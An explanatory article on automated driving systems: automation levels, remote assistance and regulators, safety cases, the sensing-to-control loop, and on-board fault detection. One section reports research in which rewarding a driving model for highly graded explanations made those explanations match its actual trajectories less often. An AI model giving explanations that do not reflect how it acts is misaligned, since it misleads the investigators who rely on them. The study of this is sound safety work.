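# Autonomous vehicles as closed loops: sensing, planning, control, human oversight and the safety case

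## What an automated driving system does and what a safety case is

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole task of driving a vehicle, without a person supervising, while it is engaged. Companies use such systems to run taxis with an empty driver's seat, usually called robotaxis, and to haul freight. A safety case is the document in which a company argues, with evidence, that its system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. California made one a condition of its permits in April 2026, as the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced. (The DMV, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, decides which companies may test and deploy driverless vehicles there.)

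The largest American operator is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. It had 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). At the end of that October, it operated in 15 US cities (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). Waymo reports more than half a million rides a week (Nusca, 2026, *What California regulators want from Waymo*). A large share of these rides are in California, where operators report their trips to the state. Waymo gave 1.53 million driverless rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Its cars had no passenger for nearly half of the miles they drove in the state that quarter, so a rate per ride and a rate per mile can give quite different impressions of the same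 fleet.

Tesla's robotaxi operation is smaller and harder to measure. On 2 December 2026 the company announced that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles, but it did not make clear whether that total includes miles driven with a human supervisor (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). According to a crowd-sourced tracker, the fleet has more than 1,300 vehicles. Some are Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals and began carrying paying passengers in Austin on 3 September. The same day, the federal vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an audit. In *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), NHTSA asks, among other things, how far Tesla's certification of the car depended on treating some federal standards as inapplicable.

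Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, also carries passengers in a vehicle without a steering wheel, and Aurora runs driverless freight trucks in Texas. The main Chinese operators are Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide. Many more companies are still testing. In June 2026 the California State Assembly counted thirty-six companies with a permit to test in the state with a driver on board, and six that had received a permit to test without a driver.

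### One trip and a blocked lane

The California DMV's draft *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines the dynamic driving task as the real-time work of steering, accelerating and braking, watching for objects and events and responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others with lights and horn. Choosing the destination and pick-up time, as a passenger does when ordering a driverless car, is not part of this task.

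Suppose a utility crew has closed an automated car's lane with cones, and the only way past is over the centre line. The car's sensors detect the cones, and perception software labels them, along with the crew's truck and a worker holding a sign. Prediction software estimates where the worker and the oncoming traffic will be in the next few seconds. Planning software picks a manoeuvre, in this case slowing down, and control software applies the brakes. This cycle, which engineers call the driving loop, repeats many times a second, each time from the car's new position. Each action changes what the sensors detect next. If the car creeps forward, its sensors get a view around the truck, but its front corner also moves to where an oncoming driver has to react to it.

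If a gap opens, the car goes round. If the software cannot determine whether crossing the line is allowed, the car can wait, send a question to a person in a control room, and use the answer to continue.

The ADS is expected to handle the street only under the conditions its maker designed it for, which are called its operational design domain (ODD). An ODD can specify road types, areas, speeds, weather and times of day. A robotaxi's ODD may well include roadworks on a dry city street but may exclude a snowstorm that starts while the car waits behind the cones. When a vehicle leaves its ODD, or a fault stops the system from driving reliably, the fallback begins. A person may take over the driving or bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, or the ADS may bring it to that condition itself. The California DMV describes this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash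 when a trip cannot or should not continue. Some risk can remain, since a car stopped beside the cones may be blocking an ambulance.

The blocked lane can leave the software with no good response even when nothing has broken and the car is still within its ODD. Much of the human work around driverless cars exists to handle such situations.

### Who must act when the system cannot

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, 0 to 5, in its standard J3016. Levels 2, 3 and 4 are the important ones for oversight, and they are easiest to tell apart by who must act when the system cannot.

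At level 2 the driver must respond to a problem at once, without waiting for a prompt. The system steers and controls the speed, but the driver has to watch the road constantly and so still performs part of the driving task. At level 3 the system performs the whole task inside its ODD, and the person in the seat may stop watching but must take over when the system requests it. At level 4 the system has to handle the problem itself, if necessary by reaching a minimal risk condition, and nobody has to take over. Level 5 would work the same way with no ODD limits. The term ADS covers only levels 3 to 5, as *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles in Public Road* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) explains, so a level 2 product is not an ADS, however well it drives.

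A level describes how the maker has divided the driving duties between person and machine, not how well the car drives, and people can still influence what a level 4 car does. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, gives preliminary findings on one such case, in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car, running a system that the company classes as level 4, was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The system then sent a prompt to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still extended. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. There was no crash, and the NTSB has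 yet to determine the probable cause. Under the standard's definitions, there was no fallback in this episode, because the ADS performed the driving task throughout, even though it moved off after the agent's answer.

### The jobs that "human oversight" can mean

The agent in Michigan was a remote assistant, someone who gives information or advice to an ADS while it continues driving. A remote driver, by contrast, performs some or all of the driving task in real time from a distance. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that the company uses no remote drivers, that its assistants do not watch vehicles continuously, and that the ADS can reject their advice. In California, remote drivers need a dedicated permit, whereas assistants need only an ordinary driving licence, according to *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a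 summary of the rules by the law firm Sidley. Requests for assistance are routine. Hubbard reports that Waymo cars in California stopped for remote help 161,824 times between July and September 2026, or roughly once every 200 miles.

Other people deal with the vehicle on the spot, either the company's own staff or police and firefighters who find a robotaxi blocking their way. California requires companies to publish a plan with instructions for emergency crews on how to move the vehicle out of traffic and check it for passengers. Companies must also give those crews access to a manual override and answer their calls within 30 seconds.

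The last group acts on many vehicles at once. Local emergency officials in California can now declare an area off limits, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars out. Engineers can change the software of a whole fleet, though not quickly. On 17 October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Waymo cars passing school buses. On 10 December, Waymo notified the agency of a recall to update 3,067 vehicles. The Austin incident happened a month later.

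Regulators can restrict a fleet too. On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco, and a day later another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the California DMV barred the company from running driverless cars on any freeway in the state, as Popa (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*. The DMV called the freeway operations an imminent hazard, which its draft rules define as a substantial likelihood of severe injury unless the agency acts before it has finished investigating. Waymo reported no injuries or collisions in the recent construction-zone incidents, and it paused freeway rides in all its other markets.

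| Role | Where | What the person does | Time to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor (level 2) | Driver's seat | Watches the road throughout and corrects the system | Immediately, often with no warning |
| Fallback driver (level 3) | Driver's seat | Takes over when the system requests it | Seconds after the request |
| Test driver | Driver's seat of a test vehicle | Supervises an ADS that is still under test | "Immediately", in the California DMV's definition |
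| Remote assistant | Control room | Answers questions and gives advice while the ADS drives | Usually seconds or longer, if the vehicle can wait |
| Remote driver | Remote driving desk | Steers, brakes and accelerates | Fractions of a second, minus the network delay |
| Field responder | Roadside | Moves or secures the vehicle and helps passengers | Minutes, mostly travel time |
| Fleet engineer or operations manager | Company | Clears cars from an area, pauses the service or changes the software | Two minutes to order cars out of an emergency area in California; weeks for a recall |
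| Regulator | Public agency | Restricts or suspends a fleet | Days (five, in November 2026) |

In a robotaxi with an empty front seat and no remote driver, nobody in this table can prevent a collision that is one second away. A Cybercab has no steering wheel, so even a passenger who noticed the danger couldn't steer away from it. The ADS has to respond to the danger on its own, and the company has to give other people good reason to believe that it will.

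### What a safety case is

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that should be true of the system, such as that the vehicle will not drive into an active work zone. Evidence is anything that bears on the claim, such as test results, engineering analyses and records from the road. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence is enough to accept the claim, including the assumptions that reasoning depends on. Large claims rest on smaller ones, and the top claim is about the whole system. In the California DMV's draft definition, the top claim is that the ADS does not pose an unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. The evidence has to cover faults in the equipment, weaknesses in a design that works as intended, the AI components, cybersecurity and how the company runs its operation.

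A safety case includes the reasoning that a list of passed tests leaves out. Suppose a company reports that its software passed a thousand simulated lane closures. A reviewer would want to know how the company chose them and whether they resemble the closures road crews set up, including those with cones in odd places. The reviewer would also want to know what counted as a pass, whether the tested version is the one now on the road, and which hazards nobody thought to test. Adding more passed tests to the list would not answer these questions.

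The Austin incident shows another way such a list can mislead. The car stopped for the school bus, so it would have passed a test of whether it does so. The problem arose afterwards, in an exchange between the software and a person. A safety case for that service also needs a claim about this exchange, with evidence on how often assistants answer wrongly and what the ADS does with a wrong answer.

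Test mileage has a similar limit. Before most companies can deploy, California requires 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and then another 50,000 without one. Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles at each stage. Sidley compares these figures with statistical research which found that directly demonstrating safety, in terms of deaths and injuries, would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. The required miles can expose a poor system, but they are far too few to prove that a system is safe. Applicants therefore also have to submit a comprehensive description of their safety case, which the DMV may ask outside experts to review. Safety cases could become more important under a bill before Congress in May 2026, which would stop states from restricting the introduction of an ADS into interstate commerce if its manufacturer has developed one.

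Even a very large driving record does not establish every safety claim. According to Nusca, Waymo has driven more than 270 million autonomous miles and reports far fewer serious crashes than comparable human drivers. The DMV still judged its freeway driving an imminent hazard, because an average over all crashes is weak evidence of how the cars behave at a coned-off freeway lane. Waymo had already stopped its freeway rides in May over similar incidents, made corrections and resumed in late July. By November its cars were driving into work zones again. To return to California's freeways, Waymo now has to show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. This claim is narrower than being safer than human drivers on average, and it needs separate evidence.

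## From sensor to steering: how the driving loop works

A car may drive into a closed work zone because its sensors missed the cones, because its software misclassified them, or because it detected the closure correctly but still planned a path through it. Each fault needs a different repair and different evidence that the repair worked.

The driving loop is traditionally a modular stack, in which a separate program handles each stage and passes a defined result to the next. Newer systems merge many of these stages into large neural networks, whose behaviour comes more from training on examples than from hand-written rules. Both designs do much the same work, but it is easier to follow in the modular one. The example is again the car behind the cones, with a worker standing beside the truck and traffic coming the other way.

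### Sensing the street and locating the car

A camera records colour and brightness, so its images can show what a sign says or whether a light is red. A flat image contains no distances, so software has to infer them from size, perspective and movement. Lidar measures distance directly by sending out laser pulses and timing the echoes. An echo that returns after 200 nanoseconds comes from about 30 metres away. Radar does the same with radio waves, and the shift in the echo's frequency also shows how fast an object is approaching or receding. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), radar also works through the heavy rain, fog and dust that obscure a camera's view.

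These sensors produce images, point clouds and radar returns, each with a time stamp and a known range of error. None of this data includes anything behind the truck. Small objects can also fall between measurements. If a lidar's beams are 0.1 degrees apart, they are 17 centimetres apart at 100 metres, so a traffic cone there returns only a handful of points.

Companies disagree about how many kinds of sensor a car needs. Waymo concludes from its driving record that cameras alone are not enough for safe driverless operation at scale, while Tesla uses no lidar or radar. Waymo's record comes from cars with cameras, lidar and radar, so it is evidence that the combination can work, but it doesn't show how the same cars would have done with cameras alone.

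The car also has to work out where it is, which engineers call localisation. Satellite positioning can be several metres out among tall buildings, enough to put the car in the wrong lane. Many systems therefore match kerbs, poles and lane markings against a detailed stored map, and use wheel rotation and motion sensors to track the car's movement between matches. The result is a position and a heading, each with an estimate of its error.

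A map can be out of date, for example if a utility crew closed a lane this morning. Waymo describes its map as a "prior", a starting belief that sensor data can override. The onboard computer can then focus on what has changed, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. Wayve, a London company that supplies driving software to carmakers, takes a different approach. Its chief executive expects it to enter new markets quickly because it does not need to map the roads first, Shirouzu reported for Reuters in July 2026.

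### Detecting and tracking what is there

Detection software turns the raw measurements into a list of objects, each typically with a position, a size, a label and a confidence score for that label. For the figure beside the truck, the scores might be 0.70 for "person" and 0.25 for "traffic barrel". The later stages lose the second possibility if the detector passes on only the top label, and they lose faint objects if it drops everything that scores below some threshold.

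A single detection gives no history, so tracking software links detections over time. The classic method, the Kalman filter, repeats two steps: it predicts where an object should be now, then corrects the prediction with the new measurement. Suppose that an oncoming car was 60 metres away a tenth of a second ago and the gap was closing at 15 metres per second. The filter predicts a distance of 58.5 metres. The lidar now measures 58.0 metres. The new estimate lies between the two figures:

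new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K is a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on whether the prediction or the measurement is more reliable. It equals P / (P + R), where P is the variance of the prediction (the square of its typical error) and R is the variance of the measurement. With a typical error of 0.6 metres in the prediction and 0.3 metres in the measurement, K is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.09), or 0.8. The new estimate is 58.1 metres, with a typical error of about 0.27 metres, which is lower than either figure's alone. The full filter corrects the speed in the same way.

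When the oncoming car passes behind the truck, the filter keeps predicting without new measurements, and its reported error grows with every cycle. The planner can use this error to leave more room around an object whose position is uncertain. However, the reported error does not cover every kind of mistake. If the software links a detection to the wrong object, or classifies a person as a barrel, the estimate can be wrong even when the reported error is small.

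Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, considers this hand-over a main weakness of modular designs. In the conference talk *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025) called the interface between perception and planning ill-defined and said it can lose critical information. A modular stack could in principle carry every uncertainty through to the end, but Elluswamy thinks this is very hard in practice.

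### Predicting several futures

The planner needs a forecast of where each road user will be over the next few seconds. The worker may stay beside the truck or step into the lane, so prediction software produces several possible paths for each road user and gives each path a probability, for example 0.90 for staying and 0.10 for stepping out. A planner that used only the most likely path would treat the worker as a fixed object.

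Separate probabilities for each road user can also mislead. Suppose a van and a cyclist are heading for the same narrow gap, and each has a 50% chance of going first. If the planner treats these chances as independent, it calculates a 25% chance that both enter the gap together and a 25% chance that both wait. In reality, one nearly always gives way. Engineers call the separate forecasts marginal predictions. A joint prediction assigns probabilities to whole combinations, such as "the van goes and the cyclist waits".

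Forecasting of this kind now uses techniques from language models. Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* presents MotionLM, a 2023 model by Seff and colleagues that treats a path as a sentence and each small movement as a word. Just as a language model picks the next word based on the conversation so far, MotionLM can pick each road user's next movement based on what the others have just done, so it predicts their movements jointly.

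The predicted futures may not include the one that happens. Elluswamy showed a clip in which a car ahead of a Tesla spun away from the Tesla's lane, hit a barrier and bounced back. A prediction that only extended the spinning car's path would have placed it safely out of the way. The Tesla requested braking of about 4 metres per second squared before the car hit the barrier. The clip shows that a learned system can anticipate an indirect danger, but because the company chose the clip, it does not show how often the system does so.

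### Choosing a path

Planning software compares possible trajectories, which are paths with a time attached to each point. A common method is to give each trajectory a penalty score and pick the lowest-scoring one that breaks no hard limits. These limits may include tyre grip, the speed limit and a requirement to avoid solid objects.

Suppose the planner for the car at the cones scores each option as the delay in seconds plus a weight W, set at 1,000, times the probability of hitting the worker, and picks the lowest score. Waiting 20 seconds for the crew to clear the lane scores 20. Driving past at normal speed takes 2 seconds, but if the car could not stop for a worker who steps out, the 10% chance of that from the prediction stage adds 100, for a total of 102. Creeping past takes 8 seconds and lets the car stop in nearly every case. The remaining 0.1% probability of hitting the worker adds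 1, for a total of 9, so the planner chooses to creep past.

With the same sensors, detections and probabilities, but with W set at 50, driving straight past would have cost 7 and creeping would have cost about 8. The planner would therefore have chosen to drive straight past. Real planners use many more terms, but they also depend on weights that somebody chose.

If engineers make the centre line a hard limit, the car gets stuck behind the cones, but if they only penalise crossing it, the car may also cross when it shouldn't. Elluswamy gives the example of a large puddle on a two-way road. A sensible driver with a clear view and no oncoming traffic goes round it on the wrong side, yet it is hard to specify in advance how bad driving through a puddle is compared with entering the oncoming lane. Tesla trains a network on a great deal of driving so that it learns such trade-offs.

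Engineers still set these weights when they train a driving model. *Alpamayo-R1* (Cao, Che, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimental driving model from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Part of its training scores each trajectory on its distance from the path a human driver took, whether it leads to a collision, and its jerk (abrupt changes in acceleration), with a separate weight for each. The weights determine how much a collision counts against a smooth ride, and their effect is harder to find in the finished network than in a line of planning code.

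### Following the path

The planner outputs a trajectory a few seconds long. In *Alpamayo-R1*, the trajectory has 64 steps, a tenth of a second apart, each with an acceleration and a curvature (how sharply the path bends). The team first trained the model on positions, but noise in the sensor data made training less stable.

Control software turns the trajectory into commands for the steering, motor and brakes. It works by feedback: it measures the gap between the planned and the actual motion and acts to reduce it. A simple steering rule is

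steering correction = −(k₁ × sideways error + k₂ × heading error)

where k₁ and k₂ set the strength of the response. If the car is 20 centimetres left of its path, the rule steers it right, and it steers less as the gap closes. Large values of k correct errors quickly. But each command takes effect a moment late, so values that are too large make the car overshoot and weave. More advanced systems use model predictive control, which simulates the vehicle's motion over a short period ahead, finds the best series of commands, applies the first and then starts again. Cao and colleagues used such a controller to follow their model's trajectories in simulation.

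The controller receives the planned path but almost none of the scene information used to choose it, so it will follow a path into the cones as closely as one around them. It can report that the car is not following the path, perhaps because the road is slippery, but not that the path itself is bad.

### How far the car travels before it responds

The car keeps moving while each stage runs. The delays in this table are assumed values for a plausible system, and they total 300 milliseconds. A car covers 13.9 metres per second at 50 km/h and 27.8 at 100 km/h.

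| Stage | Assumed delay | Running total | Distance covered by then at 50 km/h | Distance covered by then at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor capture and transfer | 50 ms | 50 ms | 0.7 m | 1.4 m |
| Localisation, detection and tracking | 60 ms | 110 ms | 1.5 m | 3.1 m |
| Prediction | 30 ms | 140 ms | 1.9 m | 3.9 m |
| Planning | 50 ms | 190 ms | 2.6 m | 5.3 m |
| Control and signal to the brakes | 10 ms | 200 ms | 2.8 m | 5.6 m |
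| Brake response | 100 ms | 300 ms | 4.2 m | 8.3 m |

The car begins to slow only then. With firm braking at 6 metres per second squared, it needs a further 16 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 64 metres from 100 km/h. In the worst case, the worker steps out just after the sensors capture the scene. If they capture it ten times a second, up to 100 milliseconds pass before the next capture, which adds up to 1.4 metres at 50 km/h and 2.8 metres at 100 km/h.

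A system can issue a new plan every tenth of a second while each plan rests on data three-tenths of a second old, because the stages work on successive captures at the same time, like stations on an assembly line. A high cycle rate therefore does not guarantee a short delay. Good software allows for the delay by predicting where every object will be when the command takes effect. This works well for a car at steady speed but poorly for a person who has just changed direction.

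Published measurements show how much computing time depends on the choice of model and computer. *Alpamayo-R1* produces a short written explanation along with each trajectory. On a workstation graphics processor, the whole computation took 99 milliseconds with the explanation and 29 without it. In the extra 70 milliseconds, a car travels about one metre at 50 km/h and two at 100 km/h. These figures cover only the network's computation; sensor capture and brake response add further delay.

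A later version was much slower on a different machine. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, ran NVIDIA's publicly released code on a small desktop computer. Preparing the input alone took about 250 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 3.5 metres. They cut the total delay by up to 69%, partly by having the model write one explanation for all its candidate trajectories instead of one for each. A safety case that quotes a delay therefore needs to state the hardware, the software version and the settings.

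A variable delay can be as much of a problem as a long one. Elluswamy argues that a single network has an advantage over modular code because it does the same amount of computation each time, whereas code with many branches can take longer in a complicated scene. This advantage shrinks if the network also writes text, because the delay then grows with the number of words. Elluswamy says Tesla's model can drive without such text-based reasoning and use it only where needed. Waymo found that vision-language models, which take in images and text together, interpret unusual scenes well but are too slow for real-time control, so it runs one alongside a faster network that handles immediate reactions.

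### What changes when the loop closes

So far we have assumed that other road users do not react to the automated car. But when the car creeps towards the centre line, an oncoming driver may slow down to let it through or speed up to get past first. The correct prediction of what the driver will do therefore depends on the car's actions, which in turn depend on the prediction. The car's movement also changes what its sensors detect next.

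This second effect can turn small errors into large ones. Suppose a network learns to drive by imitating recordings of skilled human drivers, which show the car near the middle of its lane almost all the time. If the car drifts half a metre to the left because of a small steering error, the network has few training examples that start from there. Its next output is therefore more likely to be wrong too, and the car drifts further.

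Ross and colleagues gave the standard analysis in 2011, building on earlier work. Suppose a learner makes a mistake with probability ε at each step in situations like those in the recordings. In the worst case, one mistake puts it in an unfamiliar situation and it gets every later step wrong too. A mistake at step t of a trip with T steps then leads to mistakes at the remaining T − t steps. The expected number of mistakes over the whole trip is roughly εT²/2, so it can grow with the square of the trip's length.

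With one mistake per thousand steps and ten steps a second, this worst case gives about 5 bad steps in ten seconds of driving and about 19 in twenty. If the learner could always recover within five steps, the figures would be about 0.5 and 1. The ability to recover matters as much as the rate of mistakes, but a test on fixed recordings measures only that rate.

As a remedy, Ross and colleagues proposed letting the learner act, asking the expert what it should have done in the situations it got into, adding those answers to the training data, and repeating the process. The training data then includes the learner's own errors and how to recover from them. When the expert can recover quickly from a mistake, the expected error grows only in proportion to the length of the trip.

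Developers now pursue the same aim largely in simulation. AlpaGym, which NVIDIA (2026) launched in June, lets a model drive through a simulated street where each action changes what happens next. *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* explains that this exposes compounding errors that fixed datasets miss. AlpaGym uses reinforcement learning, or training by reward. In the method it supports, the model attempts the same situation several times, and training makes it more likely to drive as it did in the attempts that scored above the group's average.

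Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a similar process, in which an AI "critic" helps to judge the driving. In a second cycle, the critic flags poor driving by the fleet on real roads, Waymo generates better alternatives for those moments, and the improved behaviour becomes training data. This is close to the 2011 remedy, except that generated corrections replace a human expert's answers. Tesla trains a network to generate the camera views that would follow from each action, then runs it in a loop with the driving network. Wayve generates video of near-collisions and sudden cut-ins that are too rare or dangerous to record, according to Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*.

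Closed-loop simulation is worth the effort because it can reveal differences between driving methods that fixed recordings barely show. *Alpamayo-R1* compared two ways of producing trajectories, using models of the same size and the same training data. On fixed recordings, the better method reduced the average distance from the human driver's path only slightly, from 0.68 to 0.64 metres, counting the best of six attempts. In closed-loop simulation, it more than doubled the distance driven between incidents that were the car's fault, from 0.59 to 1.27 kilometres.

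Even that simulation closed only part of the loop. The car's view changed with its actions, but the other vehicles and pedestrians followed their recorded paths regardless, so another driver could not brake to let the car in. AlpaGym includes traffic that reacts, and Waymo considers such traffic essential for training on events such as a car cutting across three lanes.

### Modular, end-to-end and language-based designs

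The term "end-to-end" causes some confusion because it can mean either a way of training or a design. End-to-end training uses errors in the final driving decision to adjust the whole system, including the parts that process sensor data. A system trained this way can still have separate modules, as Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov points out in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. In the purest end-to-end design, a single network takes in sensor data and outputs driving commands. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a network that also processes language and can produce a written explanation with its driving output.

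When someone investigates why a car entered a work zone, the practical difference is what they can examine between the sensor data and the steering.

| System | How it produces a driving decision | What people or monitoring software can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | A fast sensor network and a vision-language model feed a third network that predicts and plans | Objects and their attributes, road layout, predictions for other road users, the proposed trajectory |
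| Tesla | One network goes from sensor data to the next steering and acceleration | Optional extra outputs: occupied space in 3D, objects, traffic lights, road boundaries, answers in plain language |
| Wayve | One end-to-end driving engine | A "safety map" of the traffic situation and the paths the engine identifies as safe |
| NVIDIA Alpamayo | A vision-language-action model | Written reasoning and a trajectory; in Alpamayo 2 Super, also a named manoeuvre such as "yield" or "stop" |

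Waymo's engineers can test the sensor network separately by comparing its list of objects with what was in the street. If the cones are missing from the list, they can start with that network; otherwise, the fault probably lies later. A slide in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) shows that the planning network also receives embeddings, which are long strings of numbers whose meaning the system learns in training. Embeddings preserve details that no engineer thought to put on a list, which addresses Elluswamy's complaint about lossy interfaces. But people cannot read them, so a correct list of objects does not prove that the planning network based its decision on it.

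Waymo also has a separate onboard layer that checks each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that even the best AI models hallucinate, and that there is no chance to refresh the answer in a car as there is with a chatbot.

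Tesla's design goes furthest in the other direction. Elluswamy estimates that 30 seconds of input from the car's cameras and other sources amounts to about two billion tokens, the small units of data that such networks process. The network reduces these to about two tokens, which give the next steering and acceleration. A later talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, 2026), describes the danger that a network might learn to brake because tree branches are shaking, if braking and shaking branches happened to occur together in the training data. The extra outputs help engineers look for such errors. If the car scrapes past a parked vehicle, they can check whether its 3D reconstruction put that vehicle in the wrong place.

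But these outputs are by-products, and Elluswamy says only the control actions matter in the car. The network might mark the cones correctly in an extra output and still steer into them. Each Tesla also has two computer chips that run copies of the network and check each other. This protects against a failed chip, but much less against a mistake the network has learned, since both copies are likely to make it.

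Wayve gives less detail in public. Shirouzu reports that Nissan, which plans to use Wayve's software in a van in Japan, rates it the "most advanced" but finds it difficult to see how the system reaches its decisions. Understanding AI points out that Wayve's diagram of its supposedly single network includes a "safety expert sub-system", but found no details of how it works. Wayve has a practical reason to settle such questions soon, because it has announced a robotaxi prototype, built on the Nissan Leaf, for a pilot with Nissan and Uber in Tokyo from late 2026, subject to discussions with the authorities (Wayve, 2026).

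It is hard to tell from what the companies have published which design is safer. Elluswamy points to Tesla's cars coping with Chinese roads, even though the first software released there was not trained on Chinese data. Waymo points to its crash record, but its cars also differ from Tesla's in their sensors, their maps and where they run, so the record cannot isolate the effect of the design. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, told Reuters that end-to-end models should be faster to develop but declined to call either technology safer.

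### Can the written reasoning be trusted?

A vision-language-action (VLA) model can output an explanation of its driving in words, which seems to be the most convenient kind of evidence. For example, the model might output that it is moving right to avoid construction barriers, and an investigator could compare that explanation with the video. The comparison is useful only if the explanation is related to how the model produced the steering.

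Cao and colleagues measured how often a driving model's written explanations matched its trajectories. They converted each trajectory into simple manoeuvres, such as slowing down or steering left, and used fixed rules to check whether these matched the behaviour described in the text. After the model was trained on example explanations, the two agreed in 62% of cases. The researchers then rewarded the model for explanations that another AI model graded highly. The average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but agreement fell to 53%, making the explanations a less accurate guide to what the car would do.

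Adding a reward for agreement between explanation and action raised the agreement rate to 85%. A further reward for safety left it at 83% and cut the rate of close encounters with other road users from 6.2% to 3.7%. The remaining cases still matter to an investigator, although some are explanations that the rules could not interpret, which the researchers counted as failures. Agreement also does not show that the stated reason caused the action. A sentence about cones can match a swerve to the right even if something else in the image caused the swerve.

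The later model's internal structure gives some reason for caution, because Jeon and colleagues found no separate interface between its reasoning and its driving output. The trajectory generator uses the stored internal calculations behind the text and the images, so the readable sentence is only one product of those calculations. The problem extends beyond NVIDIA's model. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Hint-AD* that most earlier work on explaining driving in words did not tie the explanations to the driving system's intermediate outputs.

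The driving loop can also take spoken or typed commands as input, and the car then needs to reject dangerous ones. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells the car to reverse when someone is behind it. A conventional driving stack doesn't have to screen commands this way because it is given only a destination.

NVIDIA presents its newest model, Alpamayo 2 Super, mainly as a tool for developers. NVIDIA says the model has 34 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and suggests using it to label data, evaluate other models and train smaller ones that can run in a car. Waymo likewise trains large "teacher" models and transfers their abilities to smaller "student" models that run on board. A large model's explanations and test results are therefore only indirect evidence about the smaller model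 that drives the car.

A trajectory is easier to check than an explanation because software can compare the next few seconds of planned movement with the measured positions of cones and people, without relying on the network's explanation. Waymo's and NVIDIA's designs produce such a trajectory. Tesla's design, as Elluswamy describes it, produces only the next steering and acceleration, so a separate checker would have to predict the car's path.

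## Detecting trouble on board and bringing the vehicle to a safe state

Several monitors, including software that checks each planned trajectory, look for problems while the car drives. Detecting a problem is the first of five steps in what engineers call exception handling. The other four are diagnosing the problem, choosing a response, carrying it out and recovering.

Suppose a passing truck throws mud on the front camera as the car creeps past the cones. Monitoring software detects that part of the image has stopped changing although the car is moving. It then has to distinguish a dirty lens from the side of a truck filling the view. If it diagnoses a dirty lens, the ADS might slow down and rely on lidar and radar, or stop where it can. To recover, the car washes the lens, checks the new image and returns to normal speed. If the software mistakes the mud for a truck, the car may wait indefinitely,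 even though every later step works as designed.

### Faults that show and faults that stay hidden

A dead camera is easy to detect because its images stop arriving. A crashed program is also easy to detect, because each program sends a regular signal and a separate timer, called a watchdog, raises an alarm when the signal is late. Faults that leave the output looking normal are much harder to detect.

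| Trouble | What can reveal it | What the system can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault | Missing data, implausible values, disagreement with other sensors | A camera slightly out of line that still delivers sharp images |
| Computer fault | Late signals, failed memory checks, two processors with different results | A bug that gives both processors the same wrong result |
| ODD exit | Comparison of place, time, speed and weather with the ODD's limits | Conditions the car cannot measure, such as ice before the tyres slip |
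| Unfamiliar input | Software that compares sensor data with the training data | A strange object that resembles a familiar one |
| Unsafe plan | A check of each trajectory against distance rules and traffic law | A collision with something that perception never reported |

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts sensor faults by origin: hardware, environment, calibration, software, and combinations of these. Calibration faults can be hard to notice. For example, heat and vibration can shift a camera in its mount. If the camera turns by one degree, an object 50 metres away appears almost 90 centimetres from its true position, so a cyclist at the edge of the lane could appear to be outside it.

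Fusion, which combines data from several sensors, can keep the car driving safely through such a fault. But Possenti and colleagues point out that fusion can mask a degraded sensor without identifying it. The car may then run with less redundancy than its safety case assumes, and nobody knows the sensor needs repair. To help developers test for this, the team released software that adds 94 kinds of simulated fault to recorded camera, lidar and radar data.

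A car can also be in trouble when nothing has broken. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers hazards from a system that works as designed but is not good enough for the situation, such as when spray hides a cyclist from a working camera.

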